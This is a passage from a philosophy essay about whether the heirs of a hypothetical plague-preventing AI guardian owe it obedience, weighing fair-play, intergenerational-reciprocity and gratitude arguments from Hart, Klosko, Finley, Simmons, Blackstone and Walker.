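On Klosko's account, a good is essential to a community when there are strong, reasonable grounds to believe that its members regard it, or should regard it, as necessary for an acceptable life. Protection from engineered plagues easily meets this standard. It is much less clear that the heirs would have reasonable grounds to believe that this guardian was providing it.

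Heirs could learn little from a long quiet period about whether the guardian works. On the invented figures, if the danger was real, fifty years without a catastrophe had a 99.5% chance of happening with a working guardian and a 60.5% chance with a useless one. An heir who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 62% confident that the guardian works. There may also never have been a danger. Fifty quiet years would then have been certain, so they give her no reason to think the guardian successful rather than unnecessary. And if the catastrophe would have killed everyone, anyone alive to look back would see only quiet years.

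The guardian could publish reports of the attacks it had stopped, but the heirs would have to take its word for them, and it might have good reason to keep the details of an engineered virus secret. Independent experts could examine the evidence in private, or stage mock attacks to see whether the guardian caught them. Most people know about their own country's counter-terrorism in a similarly second-hand way. It seems reasonable to rely on experts if they were able to discover a failure and free to report it.

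Klosko and Arneson seem to give different answers if nobody outside the guardian can check whether it protects the heir. Because Klosko puts the burden of proof on the scheme's members, she apparently has no obligation until they can show that she benefits. On Arneson's view, she acts wrongly by hiding her machine if the guardian is protecting her, even if nobody can show it. In an older passage that Klosko quotes, Arneson says that someone whose belief is grossly at odds with the facts is still obligated if his ignorance is negligent or culpable, but an heir who asks for the evidence and cannot get it is not negligent.

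Klosko also distinguishes denying that climate change is happening, which he considers unreasonable, from disagreeing about what to do about it, which he thinks can be legitimate. An heir who accepts that plagues are a danger but doubts that this machine prevents them is closer to a critic of climate policy than to a denier, so the guardian's supporters ought to answer her doubt.

He also allows for deep religious and moral convictions, and would not ask whether they are reasonable. He asks whether the belief has a place in the person's life like that of an orthodox belief in God, a test he takes from *United States v. Seeger*, the US Supreme Court's 1965 decision on conscientious objectors. An heir whose faith forbade her to submit to a machine might qualify if she could show how registering would violate that faith.

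### Equal protection and unequal burdens

A guardian can protect everyone equally and still ask far more of some people than of others. Klosko doesn't require equal burdens. Some soldiers die while others have fairly pleasant duties, but he thinks all of them are obligated to serve, provided their tasks are assigned fairly and for good reasons. There are obvious reasons to inspect laboratories and not bakeries. The rules in Y also fall hardest on drivers, but drivers cause the smog, and a biologist who works with dangerous viruses is in a similar position. Our biologist's machine is harmless, so she is more like someone who has to modify a car that was already clean. She bears a burden because of what other people's machines can do, which strengthens the case for compensating her.

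Klosko weighs benefits against burdens for the community as a whole, which allows him to demand a great deal of individuals. In his view, an army may sacrifice some of its soldiers if the need is great enough and it chooses them fairly. He also imagines a plague that will kill a large part of the population unless scientists experiment on unwilling people. He says that perhaps the scientists should go ahead, and individuals would be obliged to comply. He compares this to Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which villagers draw lots to decide which of them to stone to death. Preventing plagues is a guardian's main job, so it might face such a choice sooner than an ordinary government. Many readers will think that fair play could not oblige anyone to submit to such experiments, however many lives they saved.

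Someone may also lose more from the order than she gains. Suppose the guardian has to ban research that would have led to a cure for a hereditary disease, and one heir will die of that disease within a few years. The guardian protects her from extinction as well as it protects everyone else, but on the invented figures she would have had about a 60% chance of living another fifty years with the cure and no guardian, and under the guardian she has none. By Klosko's test she is still bound, because the community as a whole gains. He would presumably compare her to a soldier whom the army sacrifices. But if the army chose by lot, the soldier had the same chance as his comrades of coming home, and before the draw he could expect to gain from the defence. The heir never had an equal chance, because she was born with the disease.

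Cullity's condition that each person gain overall would release her, and it seems the better view of what fairness can require. She may still have to leave the research alone because it could kill other people, but that would be true even if the guardian had never helped her.

Klosko accepts that people's obligations to a scheme end once it becomes unfair, though he admits it may be hard to say exactly when that happens. The political theorist Carole Pateman had argued that existing societies distribute important goods unjustly, especially to minorities and the poor. Klosko replies that even if this released some people from their obligations, enough others might remain bound. A state can probably manage with only some people bound. Guardian B would find it harder, because the heirs with the best claim to release are likely to include people whose work the rules restrict most and whose compliance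 it needs most.

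## Who could claim a fair share from the heirs: the founders, each other or the machine?

On Hart's account, people owe a duty of fair play to those who have followed the rules, not to the officials who enforce them. A machine that inspects laboratories acts as an official, so enforcing the rules would not by itself give it a claim on the heirs. But the machine also does much of the protecting, and the founders worked to build it. Whether the machine, the founders or the other heirs have a claim in fairness depends on what each has given up.

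### What a machine would have to give up

Under guardian A nobody restrains themselves, so no neighbour can complain that our biologist has left her share of the work to him. Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, imagines a wonderful singer who practises on the village green instead of at home. People who hear him owe him nothing, partly because the pleasure is so small, but also because he sings for fun and gives up nothing to do it. Finley writes, "A fair share of no costs is no costs". A guardian gives people far more than a song does, but if nobody bears a burden, there is still none to share.

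Running the machine would presumably use resources. If it takes electricity that a town could have used, the townspeople bear a burden and might reasonably ask others to share it. Neyman's night watchman, which would earn its own resources by trading, might not impose even that burden on anyone.

Perhaps the machine itself bears a burden. In his chapter "Fair Play and Artificial Agents", Finley uses "artificial agents" to mean states and corporations, not AI systems. His main example is Italy, whose navy began rescuing migrants in the Mediterranean in 2013, and he asks whether other European states owed it a share of the cost. But his definition of an agent, taken from Christian List and Philip Pettit, is wide enough to include machines. An agent represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act when the two don't match. Finley notes that even simple robots meet this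 definition, and a guardian certainly would.

He thinks such an agent can have duties of fair play only if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and only if things can go well or badly for it. Fair play compares benefits with burdens, and something that cannot be better or worse off has neither. A claimant must also be capable of being better or worse off, because a guardian could hardly ask the heirs to share its burdens if nothing could be a burden to it.

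Finley concludes that an artefact, such as a state or a robot, does well when it performs its function well. He assumes that states and robots have no experiences, so pleasure and pain cannot make things go well for them. He also denies that getting what they want makes things go well for them, because a state that wanted to squash a duck would be no better off for having squashed it. On his account, nuclear weapons do very well as bombs, though he thinks it would be better if none existed. What is good for an artefact therefore matters only if it serves something that matters in its own right, such as people's lives.

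He applies this to burdens in an invented version of the Italian case. Volunteers and donors run the navy, and none gives more than they are willing to. The rescues strain the navy badly, but no person bears an unwelcome burden, so other states do nothing morally objectionable by leaving all the work to Italy. If a guardian has no experiences, the heirs would be in the same position as those other states. The guardian's processors might wear out and its other projects might stand idle, but the heirs would not be treating it unfairly.

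Finley assumes without argument that robots have no experiences. Suppose he is wrong about the guardian, and it finds centuries of watching laboratories tedious or painful. If the founders designed it to enjoy the work and want nothing else, it is closer to the singer, although a nurse who loves her job still gets tired and deserves her wages. If they gave it other wants and made it stand guard anyway, it has a serious complaint against them for conscripting it. The heirs could respond by letting it stop or making the work easier, but it isn't clear that obeying it would help.

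### Achilles and the farmers

Even a guardian that suffered might not be a cooperator, since it could be doing all the protecting alone, and Hart's principle applies to joint enterprises. Finley argues that fair play does not require a joint enterprise, and his main example is a lone protector.

In an example Finley discusses, Achilles survives the Trojan War and becomes a farmer in a valley with one narrow entrance. Whenever barbarians attack, he fights them in the pass, where they can reach him only two or three at a time. He wins, but he is painfully wounded every time. The other farmers would only get in his way. He would fight even if they did nothing for him, because otherwise he would die along with them. He asks them to share the burden, perhaps by giving him some of what they grow. Finley thinks they owe him this, even in a version where Achilles announces in the village that he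 wishes he could leave them to the barbarians.

Finley compares this Achilles to a hot-dog seller who insults your taste in food and hopes you are ruining your diet. You still have to pay if you take a hot dog. But you can walk away from the stand, whereas the farmers cannot avoid being safe, and Achilles had no practical way to agree a price with them beforehand. Finley therefore limits what each farmer owes to what he would have agreed to pay or a share of the costs in proportion to his benefit, whichever is lower.

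When the benefit is survival, people would agree to give up almost anything for it, so the limit on what a protector can demand comes almost entirely from the burdens it bears. This limit stops Achilles from demanding everything the farmers would give up to stay alive. It also means that a guardian with no burdens can demand nothing, however many people it saves. If Achilles had been as invulnerable as later legend made him, and had fought for fun, the farmers would have had no burdens to share.

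Achilles also asks for food rather than obedience. For a guardian that suffered, the equivalent might be repairs or rest. Our biologist's registration might count as help if it spared the guardian a long search of her laboratory. But then it would be like a farmer keeping a fire lit for Achilles in the pass, and some other help might do just as well.

### Strangers under the same rules

Under guardians B and C, other heirs do bear burdens, so they may have the claim that Hart described. However, Simmons doubts that people in a large society are really cooperating. He argues that there is no cooperative scheme where there is "no consciousness of cooperation, no common plan or purpose", and that few of us think of political life as making sacrifices together to improve the common lot.

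This objection differs from his point that most citizens have not accepted the benefits of government. As Arneson (2011) explains it, this objection concerns the people who provide the benefits. If they lack the intentions of cooperators, nobody owes them anything under the principle, even if their actions happen to benefit others.

In a 2001 essay that Finley quotes, Simmons says that cooperators deliberately make sacrifices for a common good because they have reason to believe that most others will "freely make the same sacrifices". People who obey the law, by contrast, usually act from fear, habit or blind reverence, or because morality requires the same thing anyway. Simmons concludes that someone who disobeys is not taking advantage of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks modern political societies are too large and impersonal to be cooperative enterprises.

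A worldwide guardian would be larger and more impersonal than any state. Our biologist will never meet most of the people whose restraint protects her. Because a machine issues the rules, she could easily come to think she buys safety from it by registering, much as Simmons's citizens think they buy protection with their taxes.

Size alone doesn't seem to matter much. The passengers on a national railway are strangers too, and a fare-dodger still treats them unfairly. Buyers can also still owe each other something when they buy from a supplier. Suppose the boiler in a building of ten flats breaks down, and nine households pay for a new one that heats all ten. Once they have paid the shop, it has no further claim on anyone, so if the tenth household owes a share, it owes it to the other nine. Similarly, the guardian gains nothing from our biologist's registration, but her neighbours have already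 done their part.

Simmons's point about motives is harder to answer. Finley replies that motives don't matter. In another version of his story, only two farmers live in the valley, and neither knows that the other exists. Achilles intends to cooperate with both and makes a separate arrangement with each. Finley thinks both farmers have obligations, although neither intends to benefit the other. But they owe them to Achilles, who suffered the wounds. Our biologist owes her neighbours something only if they have borne a burden too. A biologist across town who gave up an experiment or lost a day to the inspectors has borne one, even if he complained throughout.

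The baker next door probably has no claim on our biologist. She is safer because he doesn't make viruses, but he never wanted to make them, and it would be strange if she owed him something for that. So under guardian B, the people with a claim on her may be a fairly small group, mostly other biologists. Under guardian C, the baker pays taxes and can expect her to pay hers, but that doesn't obviously entitle him to have her register her machine.

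Finley's view has a problem of its own. Canadians who live near the border benefit somewhat from protection that Americans pay for. He thinks they currently owe the United States no taxes, because they could reasonably reject the demand. But he accepts that they would owe something if the benefits were large enough and the American government published a fair way to calculate each person's share. Many readers will think this shows that intentions matter after all. Finley replies that requiring good intentions would not avoid the problem, since Americans might be glad to benefit Canadians who paid their share. That seems right, but both views still have an awkward result if one country builds a protective machine and charges everyone else for it.

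### Would fear have done as well?

Durning's objection also depends on why people comply. If her neighbours' fear of the inspectors would have made our biologist just as safe, their obedience as such gives her no benefit to return.

A frightened neighbour may still have some claim on her, but perhaps she owes him only what he did himself, which was to register when he had reason to be afraid. She wants to know whether to register a machine that the inspectors will probably never find.

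Whether fear would have worked as well depends on how strong the guardian is. Suppose it can find 100 hidden machines a year, and an owner loses 100 if caught and 10 by registering. These invented numbers show how one owner's risk depends on what the others do.

| Machines that owners are hiding | Chance that the guardian finds a given machine this year | Expected loss from hiding it |
|---|---|---|
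| 200 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 2 |

While fewer than 1,000 machines are hidden, registering costs an owner less than hiding, so fear of being caught can be enough to make owners register. In an ordinary year, people would be equally safe whether their neighbours registered from fear or from duty. But suppose a scandal about the inspectors leads 5,000 owners to stop registering. Hiding a machine now costs an owner 2 on average, while registering it costs 10, so anyone who acts only from fear will go on hiding. If most of these owners had registered because the rule required it, they might have kept registering through the scandal, and the threat of being caught would still have deterred everyone else.

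So neighbours who would register even if they weren't afraid provide an extra benefit, a sort of insurance against collapse. To show them similar restraint, our biologist, who isn't afraid, has to register too. This seems to be the best reply to Durning on behalf of guardian B, but it works only if there are many such neighbours. In a population that complied purely from fear, she would have no such insurance and so no benefit of this kind to return.

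The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute depends on whether a society can survive if its members see themselves only as buyers of government services who comply under threat. On these figures, guardian B could survive with such subjects for a long time if nothing went badly wrong. A guardian that could find every machine wouldn't need its subjects to see themselves as more than that, so Durning's objection would be much stronger against it.

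### Restraint that the guardian compels

A guardian might also make some violations impossible. Suppose it puts locks on all new DNA machines so that they cannot make certain strands. Their owners cannot do some of the research they wanted to do, and our biologist, whose old machine has no lock, is safer as a result. But Hart speaks of people who have "submitted" to restrictions, and these owners did not submit, because the guardian gave them no choice.

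Compulsion does not always seem to cancel a person's claim. Conscripts have less choice than volunteers, yet someone who dodges a fair draft in a necessary war seems to treat conscripts at least as unfairly as volunteers. Hart's idea of equal freedom also supports the claim of people who own locked machines, because our biologist is free to do things that they cannot.

On the other hand, suppose a tyrant's soldiers round up villagers to build a road. A man who hides from the soldiers does not seem to wrong the villagers they caught, even if he later uses the road. He might owe them help or compensation, but surely not forced labour. The difference seems to be that the draft could justly demand service from everyone, but the tyrant had no right to anyone's labour. If so, the owners' compelled restraint entitles them to similar restraint from others only if the order imposed it legitimately,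 and defenders of fair play cannot use the owners' sacrifice to prove that it did.

Fairness matters here only because the guardian can't lock every machine. If it could, our biologist couldn't break the rule either.

### Claims that the founders might leave behind

The founders may have given up more than anyone. Perhaps they spent much of their wealth on the guardian, or closed their own laboratories decades before it could protect them. While they were alive and following the rules, they had the same claims on their neighbours as anybody else. But an heir born after their deaths can't restrain herself for their benefit. In *Justice Between Generations*, Meijers (2018) makes the general point about reciprocity that people can pass things on to later generations, who can't give anything back.

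One answer to this problem is that the dead still have claims. Gosseries and Meyer describe the philosopher Janna Thompson's argument that people have interests that extend beyond their own lives, for example in what happens to their children, reputations and unfinished projects. People care so much about these interests that they tend to make demands on their successors, and Thompson thinks successors should meet the morally legitimate ones. Members of a community also have a moral interest in maintaining the practices that let everyone make such demands.

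An heir who hopes that people will respect her will after her death can see the point of this. But it supports only legitimate demands, and Locke's objection was that fathers have no right to decide what government their grown children will live under. The founders could reasonably ask the heirs not to dismantle the guardian carelessly. Asking them to keep the limit on DNA strands exactly where the founders set it would be closer to what Locke ruled out.

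The founders could also arrange for repayment in advance by borrowing. In *Intergenerational Equity*, a paper for the Australian parliament, Thompson (2003) discusses a "benefiter-pays" principle, under which people who benefit from public spending should contribute and others should not have to. Governments often borrow to build things that later taxpayers will use. She notes that the principle might even prevent the present generation from paying for nuclear waste facilities that will benefit only future people. If the founders paid for the guardian with a loan and left the heirs to repay it, the founders would have sacrificed less. The heirs would owe money to the lenders, if the loan bound them at all, but the lenders would have no interest in our biologist's machine.

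A founding country could outlive its founders because, as Finley points out, states can survive indefinitely. He imagines China paying for a huge clean-energy programme whose benefits mostly come after people now living have died. He thinks the programme could give other states obligations straight away, if part of a state's function is to protect its population over time. By the same reasoning, a country that built a guardian might still be asking other countries for contributions two centuries later. But on Finley's account, a state's costs matter only because of how they affect people or something else of value. If the founding country's present citizens are no poorer and no longer paying for the guardian, it is hard to see what burden they would be asking anyone to share.

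### Passing the benefit on

If nobody can return the founders' favor, perhaps the heirs should do for later people what the founders did for them. Philosophers call this indirect reciprocity. Lawrence Becker, in his 1986 book *Reciprocity*, held that we should return good for good even when we did not ask for the good we received, and that we can return what earlier generations gave us by benefiting later ones. Axel Gosseries describes a version in which each generation must pass on at least as much as it inherited, and Edward Page has applied similar reasoning to climate change.

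Brian Barry thought this was a mistake. If someone hands him a toffee apple out of the blue and he enjoys it, he said, he has no duty, however small, to hand out toffee apples to other people. Similarly, if a stranger sends you ten pounds in a chain letter that tells you to send ten pounds to somebody else, the letter doesn't oblige you to do it.

A defender might answer that toffee apples are trivial, as Klosko said of Nozick's examples. Suppose the gift is a village well. It would clearly be wrong for the people who inherited it to poison it before they died, but it would be just as wrong for the people who dug it, who inherited no well. Poisoning it is wrong because it harms the people who need the water. This seems to me a serious problem for indirect reciprocity as a separate source of duty, because the duty looks the same whether or not anyone received anything first.

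The heirs' duties also depend on how the guardian was passed to them. Gosseries and Meyer mention that one generation's legacy to the next might be a gift from parents, a loan from children, a right of use or a trust, each with different consequences. If the guardian was a gift, the founders have no claim over what the heirs do with it. If the founders left it in trust, the heirs must look after it, but they owe that duty to the beneficiaries, who are people not yet born.

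Suppose that the heirs have a debt of this kind. They would owe it to their successors, who need safety but not necessarily this guardian. Environmental economists similarly disagree about whether people who use up natural resources can make up for it with machines and buildings. Meijers calls those who think they can defenders of weak sustainability. If many people think that even parts of nature can be replaced, it is hard to see why a protective machine could not be. If the heirs found a safer arrangement, or one nearly as safe that left their children free to amend it, they could settle the debt by replacing the guardian. Our biologist would not settle it by quietly refusing to register, but one harmless machine would hardly reduce what she passed on.

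Indirect reciprocity might also count against the founders. They inherited a dangerous world, but also the freedom to decide what to do about it. If they should pass on at least as much as they received, they may owe the heirs some of that freedom as well as safety. They could not escape this obligation by raising children who didn't miss the freedom. In a parallel example from Meijers, one generation uses up the Earth's resources and teaches its children to be content with very little. The children are as happy as their parents were, but their parents still seem to have treated them unjustly.

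### Generations that overlap

Generations overlap, as Hume pointed out, so the founders and the heirs are not as separate as they have looked so far. Suppose one founder is 20 when the guardian begins its work and dies 65 years later. Our biologist's grandfather, born in year 40, knows this founder for 25 years. Our biologist is born in year 100 and is 25 when her grandfather dies. A single person connects her with someone who helped to set up the order more than a century earlier.

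The overlap means she always has living people to whom she can owe something. When she turns 18, her older neighbours have been registering their machines since before she was born, which has protected her throughout her childhood. They will need protection for the rest of their lives, so she can return their restraint directly. Arneson's view doesn't require her to have accepted the benefit. Those who do require acceptance will say that a child accepts nothing, but she is still benefiting as an adult.

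Meijers reports that David Gauthier, Gosseries and Joseph Heath have suggested that reciprocity between overlapping generations might form a chain linking distant ones, though Gustaf Arrhenius has argued against the idea. One reason for doubt is that neighbouring generations can benefit each other at the expense of later generations. The old and the young might agree to spend the guardian's repair fund on pensions and schools, knowing that the machine would not fail for another hundred years. They would have treated each other fairly, but the people living when it failed would have had no part in the agreement.

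The chain of obligations also doesn't give the founders a claim on later generations. The grandfather may have owed restraint to the founder, and the biologist may owe it to the grandfather, but it doesn't follow that she owes the founder anything. If I owe my neighbour a day's work and my daughter owes me one, my neighbour can't simply demand a day's work from her.

Meijers describes a more promising argument from Gosseries and Anca Gheaus. Adults have duties of justice to the children now alive, who will have the same duties to their own children. It would be wrong for adults to leave these children unable to meet those duties. This gives people a duty concerning distant generations, even if they do not owe it to those generations. Today's adults should not spend the repair fund, because that would leave their children or grandchildren unable to protect the next generation. For the same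 reason, they should perhaps not leave an order that nobody can alter, since the next generation may have to alter it to treat its own children justly.

If fairness is owed to the living people who bear the burdens, they can also waive their claim to it. If all the biologists who register small DNA machines decided that nobody needed to register them any more, none of them could accuse our biologist of leaving her share to the others. They could not waive anyone else's claim to be safe, so their decision would settle the matter only if the machines were harmless. But they would not need the founders' permission, and the guardian could no longer justify enforcing the rule as fairness to them.

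## Do the heirs owe gratitude, and does gratitude require obedience?

Under fair play, the dead founders have no claim on our biologist, and neither does a guardian that bears no burden. Gratitude might give them one. A man who wakes in hospital and learns that a stranger dragged him from a burning car owes the stranger something, although he never asked for help and they share no scheme or rules. An heir seems to be in much the same position. Simmons even thinks that Nozick's example of the thrown book is about gratitude, and that it shows that people cannot create debts by forcing benefits on others, but not that cooperative schemes create none.

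Gratitude, unlike fair play, also depends on the benefactor's reasons. A neighbour who registers his machine purely for his own safety can still complain if others don't register theirs, but you owe no gratitude to someone who helps you purely for his own ends. Whether the heirs owe gratitude therefore depends partly on why the founders built the guardian, and on whether a machine can have reasons of the right kind.

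### The laws that raised Socrates

In the *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens confronting him as he considers escape. They ask whether he has any complaint about the marriage laws under which his parents had him, or those under which his father educated him. When he says he has none, they reply that he is their child and must either persuade his city that it is wrong or do what it orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes this as an argument from membership, though an earlier version of the entry said it contained a hint of gratitude.

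An heir's parents may likewise have met, and sent her to school, in a world the guardian kept safe. But Socrates was about seventy, and few people think a man of seventy must still obey his father. First Things' *Limits of gratitude* quotes a related objection from Andrés Rosler, a scholar of Aristotle. If people need a political community to develop, that shows they are political animals, not that they must obey the community they happen to live in. Someone who learned to reason under a tyranny may use her reason to oppose it.

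### Allegiance from the cradle

English law long held that protection at birth created a lifelong bond. In the leading case, from 1608, a small child named Robert Calvin claimed land in England that Richard and Nicholas Smith had taken. He was born in Scotland after its king, James, had also become king of England in 1603. As Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *American Constitutionalism*, the Smiths argued that Calvin could not own English land because he was an alien. The judges decided for Calvin because he was born under the protection of the same king. The heir here wanted the allegiance, since it brought him his land.

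The chief justice, Edward Coke, in *Calvin's Case*, described a double bond. The subject owes the king obedience "as soon as he is born", the king owes the subject protection, and each duty brings the other with it. A friendly foreigner owed obedience only while he was in England. Perkin Warbeck, a Fleming who invaded while posing as a son of Edward IV, had never been under the king's protection, so the ordinary courts could not try him for treason. (He was still executed, under martial law.)

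Coke based allegiance on the law of nature, not on gratitude. Part of his reasoning is circular. He argues that allegiance must come from the law of nature because nobody can alter it, and that nobody can alter it because it comes from the law of nature.

William Blackstone, in his *Commentaries* of 1765, called allegiance a "debt of gratitude". He argued that the king protects his subjects in infancy, when they cannot protect themselves, so they owe him allegiance for life. An Englishman who moved to China would still owe it twenty years later, even if he had sworn allegiance to another ruler. Only the legislature could release him. Blackstone also mentions an implied contract to exchange loyalty for protection, but that is a different argument, and newborns cannot make contracts.

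Blackstone's chapter on parents makes the lifelong debt look odd. According to the *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, children owe their parents obedience until they are twenty-one and "honour and reverence ever after". They should also protect their parents in old age, as their parents protected them in infancy. Parents surely do more for a baby than a king does, yet subjects owe the king obedience for life. If heirs owed a guardian what Blackstone thinks children owe their parents, our biologist would have had to obey it as a girl. As an adult she would owe it respect and perhaps help with repairs, but not obedience.

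### How the lifelong debt ended

The doctrine became awkward once people were emigrating in large numbers. According to a House of Commons speech of March 1868, recorded in Hansard, a man born British might become a French field marshal or a member of the United States Congress, and the Crown would still claim his allegiance.

That July the U.S. Congress passed the Expatriation Act, which declared that giving up one's allegiance was "a natural and inherent right of all people", indispensable to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. The Act said that foreign states were claiming naturalised Americans, and even their descendants, as subjects, and that public peace required the government to reject the claim.

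Britain gave way two years later, with a law that Motley's *Naturalization Law* dates to 12 May 1870. Under it, a British subject who voluntarily became a citizen of another country ceased to be British. Some of the reasons were practical. Hansard records a speaker in the House of Lords who thought that critics had hardly been fair to the old doctrine but accepted that it had to go. It had helped to cause the War of 1812 and might cause trouble with the United States again. During the American Civil War, people with two nationalities had wanted the advantages of both without the burdens of either. The Lord Chief Justice, Alexander Cockburn, went further, and The Spectator's *The Lord Chief Justice on Naturalization* (1869) agreed with him that the old rule "has not a leg to stand on", with only Coke, Blackstone and long usage to support it.

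Neither law denied that emigrants owed their old country gratitude. The British law even fits Blackstone's theory, since he allowed the legislature to release a subject from allegiance, as a creditor may forgive a debt. The American law implies that there was no debt to forgive. But moving abroad does not normally cancel a debt of gratitude. The reforms treated gratitude and allegiance as separate, since an Englishman naturalised in America could remain grateful to the country that had protected him as a child, but after 1870 he no longer had to obey it.

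Citizenship by birth survived. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in the same month as the Expatriation Act, gave it to people born in the United States, and in 1898 the Supreme Court held that this covered nearly all of them. In Britain, a 1914 law still made people born in the king's dominions British subjects, though it let those born with a second nationality give up the British one as adults. Americans still argue about how citizenship by birth relates to perpetual allegiance. Imprimis (2026), a Hillsdale College publication, equates Blackstone's birthright subjectship with perpetual allegiance, which it says the country's founders rejected. But a government can give a child a status at birth without holding the adult to it for life. A guardian could protect every child on the same terms, but as adults they would have no other allegiance to take up.

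### Walker's argument

In 1988 the philosopher A. D. M. Walker revived the argument in a form that does not treat obedience as repayment. As Klosko (1991) explains in *Four Arguments Against Political Obligations from Gratitude*, Walker thinks that a grateful person must do two things. She must show her benefactor that she is grateful, and she must not act in ways that are incompatible with appreciation and goodwill. Most of us gossip about acquaintances without much guilt, for example, but would feel bad about gossiping about someone who had helped us a great deal. Liberties, a European civil rights group, gives a plain summary of the argument, which has five steps:

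1. Anyone who receives benefits from another has a duty of gratitude not to act against the benefactor's interests.
2. Every citizen has received benefits from the state.
3. So every citizen has a duty of gratitude not to act against the state's interests.
4. Breaking the law is against the state's interests.
5. So every citizen has a duty of gratitude to obey the law.

The third and fifth steps follow from the others, so a critic has to attack the first, second or fourth.

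### When a benefit deserves thanks

The first step is too broad as it stands. If a mugger runs away because a man happens to walk past, the victim may be delighted, but he owes the man nothing. Simmons thinks that a debt of gratitude arises only if five conditions hold:

1. The benefactor made some special effort or sacrifice.
2. The benefactor acted intentionally, voluntarily and not out of self-interest.
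3. The benefactor did not force the benefit on the recipient without justification.
4. The recipient wants the benefit.
5. The recipient does not object to getting it from this benefactor.

The last two conditions allow for people who are not thinking clearly. In one of his examples, a friend follows an alcoholic around for months, snatching every drink from his hand. The alcoholic hates it at the time, but he owes the friend gratitude.

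A benefactor may also deserve thanks for doing his duty. Simmons imagines a medical student who damages his car while driving a dying man to hospital. The student had a duty to do this, but the patient should still pay for the repairs if he can. A club treasurer who hands a member her share of the profits, however, earns no gratitude. Simmons admits that he has no clear rule for separating these cases. This leaves it unclear whether heirs owe gratitude for protection, since they might have a right to it just as club members have a right to their shares.

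He argues that states fail the first two conditions. Protecting one more citizen costs a government almost nothing, and the citizens pay for it anyway. Governments also often act to win votes or prestige, if they can have motives at all. If an official makes a personal sacrifice, citizens owe gratitude to the official rather than the state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that fellow citizens do make sacrifices, but only because they are compelled to, so they don't earn gratitude either. The same would be true of neighbours who register their machines only because guardian B forces them to.

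### Founders with mixed motives

Suppose one founder gave away her fortune because she feared for people not yet born, while another got rich selling processors for the guardian. Under Simmons's conditions, the heirs could owe gratitude to the first but not to the second. They would not owe gratitude to the founders as a group, because members of a group seldom all act for the same reason.

Most founders would probably want to save themselves and their children, but also care somewhat about everyone who came later. Simmons's examples of disqualifying motives involve people who help others only to serve themselves, so they leave room for mixed motives. One way to judge whether the founders cared about the heirs is to look at what they did beyond what they needed for themselves. If a machine that lasted sixty years would have protected them until they died, and they paid twice as much for one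 that would last for centuries, the extra money is good evidence that they did.

The heirs have to want the protection too. They could not want anything before they were born, but a baby would want safety if she understood the danger, and most adults do want it. The fifth condition, that the recipient does not object to who provides the benefit, is more likely to fail. Simmons may want his lawn mowed and still prefer not to be indebted to the neighbour who mows it. Our biologist may want protection from plagues but not want it provided by a machine that nobody can vote out. If so, on Simmons's account she owes the founders no gratitude, however much they gave up.

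If she does owe the founders something, registering her machine does not seem to repay them. They died a century ago and cannot enjoy a favour. She can still show gratitude by speaking well of them or looking after what they built. Defenders of indirect reciprocity suggest passing the benefit on, but that would require her to help later people, and her machine does them no harm. Hiding it does not seem to show ill will towards the founders either.

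### Thanking a machine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on gratitude distinguishes being grateful to someone from being grateful that something is the case. Simmons might be grateful that a late taxi made him miss a plane that then crashed, but this means only that he is pleased, and he owes nothing to the taxi or its driver. If the guardian has no experiences and gives up nothing, it fails Simmons's first condition, and the heirs can be glad that it exists much as he is glad that the taxi was late.

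Still, a benefactor probably doesn't always have to give something up to be owed gratitude. Walker describes a strong swimmer, already in the water, who notices a drowning man and rescues him without any special effort. Klosko accepts that the man should be grateful, though he thinks a simple expression of thanks is enough. That seems right. The swimmer deserves thanks because he could have swum on but took the trouble to care, even if it was very little trouble.

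Whether a guardian could be like the swimmer depends on what goes on inside it. It would stop plagues on purpose, at least in the sense that stopping them was its goal. The heirs could owe it thanks even though the founders gave it that goal, since nobody chooses their upbringing and we still thank kind people whose parents taught them to be kind. If the guardian really cared about the heirs, they should probably thank it. If it had other wants and the founders' controls forced it to stand guard, it would be like the man in another of Simmons's examples, who helps someone because there is a gun at his back. He earns no gratitude. Once the gunman has lost control, he may be entitled to ask for the benefit back if it can be returned, but the heirs could hardly return years of safety.

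The argument from gratitude fits a guardian better than a modern state in one respect. Simmons allows that subjects might owe political obligations of gratitude to a simple absolute monarch, "Rex", if he made significant sacrifices for them for the right reasons. Rex has no private capacity separate from his office, so a debt to him is also a debt to the government. A guardian probably wouldn't have a separate private capacity either. But people who object to absolute monarchy will not be reassured that the argument fits that form of government best, and a guardian might not make any sacrifices.

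### Too vague and too weak

Suppose our biologist does owe the guardian gratitude. M. B. E. Smith, whom Simmons quotes, accepts that cheerful obedience may be the best way to show gratitude to a government, but denies that anyone must show it in the most convincing way. Nannerl Henry held that gratitude to a government requires obedience because governments cannot provide their services without it. Simmons answers with the example of a benefactor, Jones, who needs a kidney machine to stay alive. You may owe Jones a good deal, but it does not follow that you must find him one or pay for it.

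Walker's version avoids this reply because it forbids harming a benefactor and does not require any particular service. Even if you don't have to buy Jones a kidney machine, you must not unplug the one he has. Likewise, it would be ungrateful to sabotage a guardian that had earned your thanks. It is less clear that failing to fill in the guardian's forms is comparable to unplugging Jones's machine.

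Klosko raises this difficulty about states. If one person in a large country evades her taxes, the government will not notice. Walker could say that evasion is against the state's interests even when it does no harm. But then it might also be against its interests to criticise the budget or tell jokes about the vice-president, since officials need some respect to govern. If only substantial harm counts, gratitude does not forbid the tax evasion. Walker, drawing on Parfit, answers that we should judge each act together with all similar acts, because together they do great damage. Klosko doubts that Parfit's reasoning works and prefers fair play, which can condemn an evader who harms nobody.

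It is also unclear what a guardian's interests are. If its only interest is in protecting people, then acting against its interests means putting people in danger, which our biologist must not do anyway. If it also wants to be obeyed for its own sake, gratitude would oblige her to flatter it, which is a poor reason to register a harmless machine.

Klosko argues that even where gratitude does require something, it is usually too weak to support a duty to obey the law. If your house is on fire and a passer-by phones the fire brigade, who save your children, you owe him thanks and not much more. If he runs into the flames and is badly burned saving them, you owe him far more, although the benefit is the same. A strong obligation of gratitude therefore requires a large effort as well as a large benefit. If a guardian saved everyone on Earth without effort, we would owe it little more than thanks.

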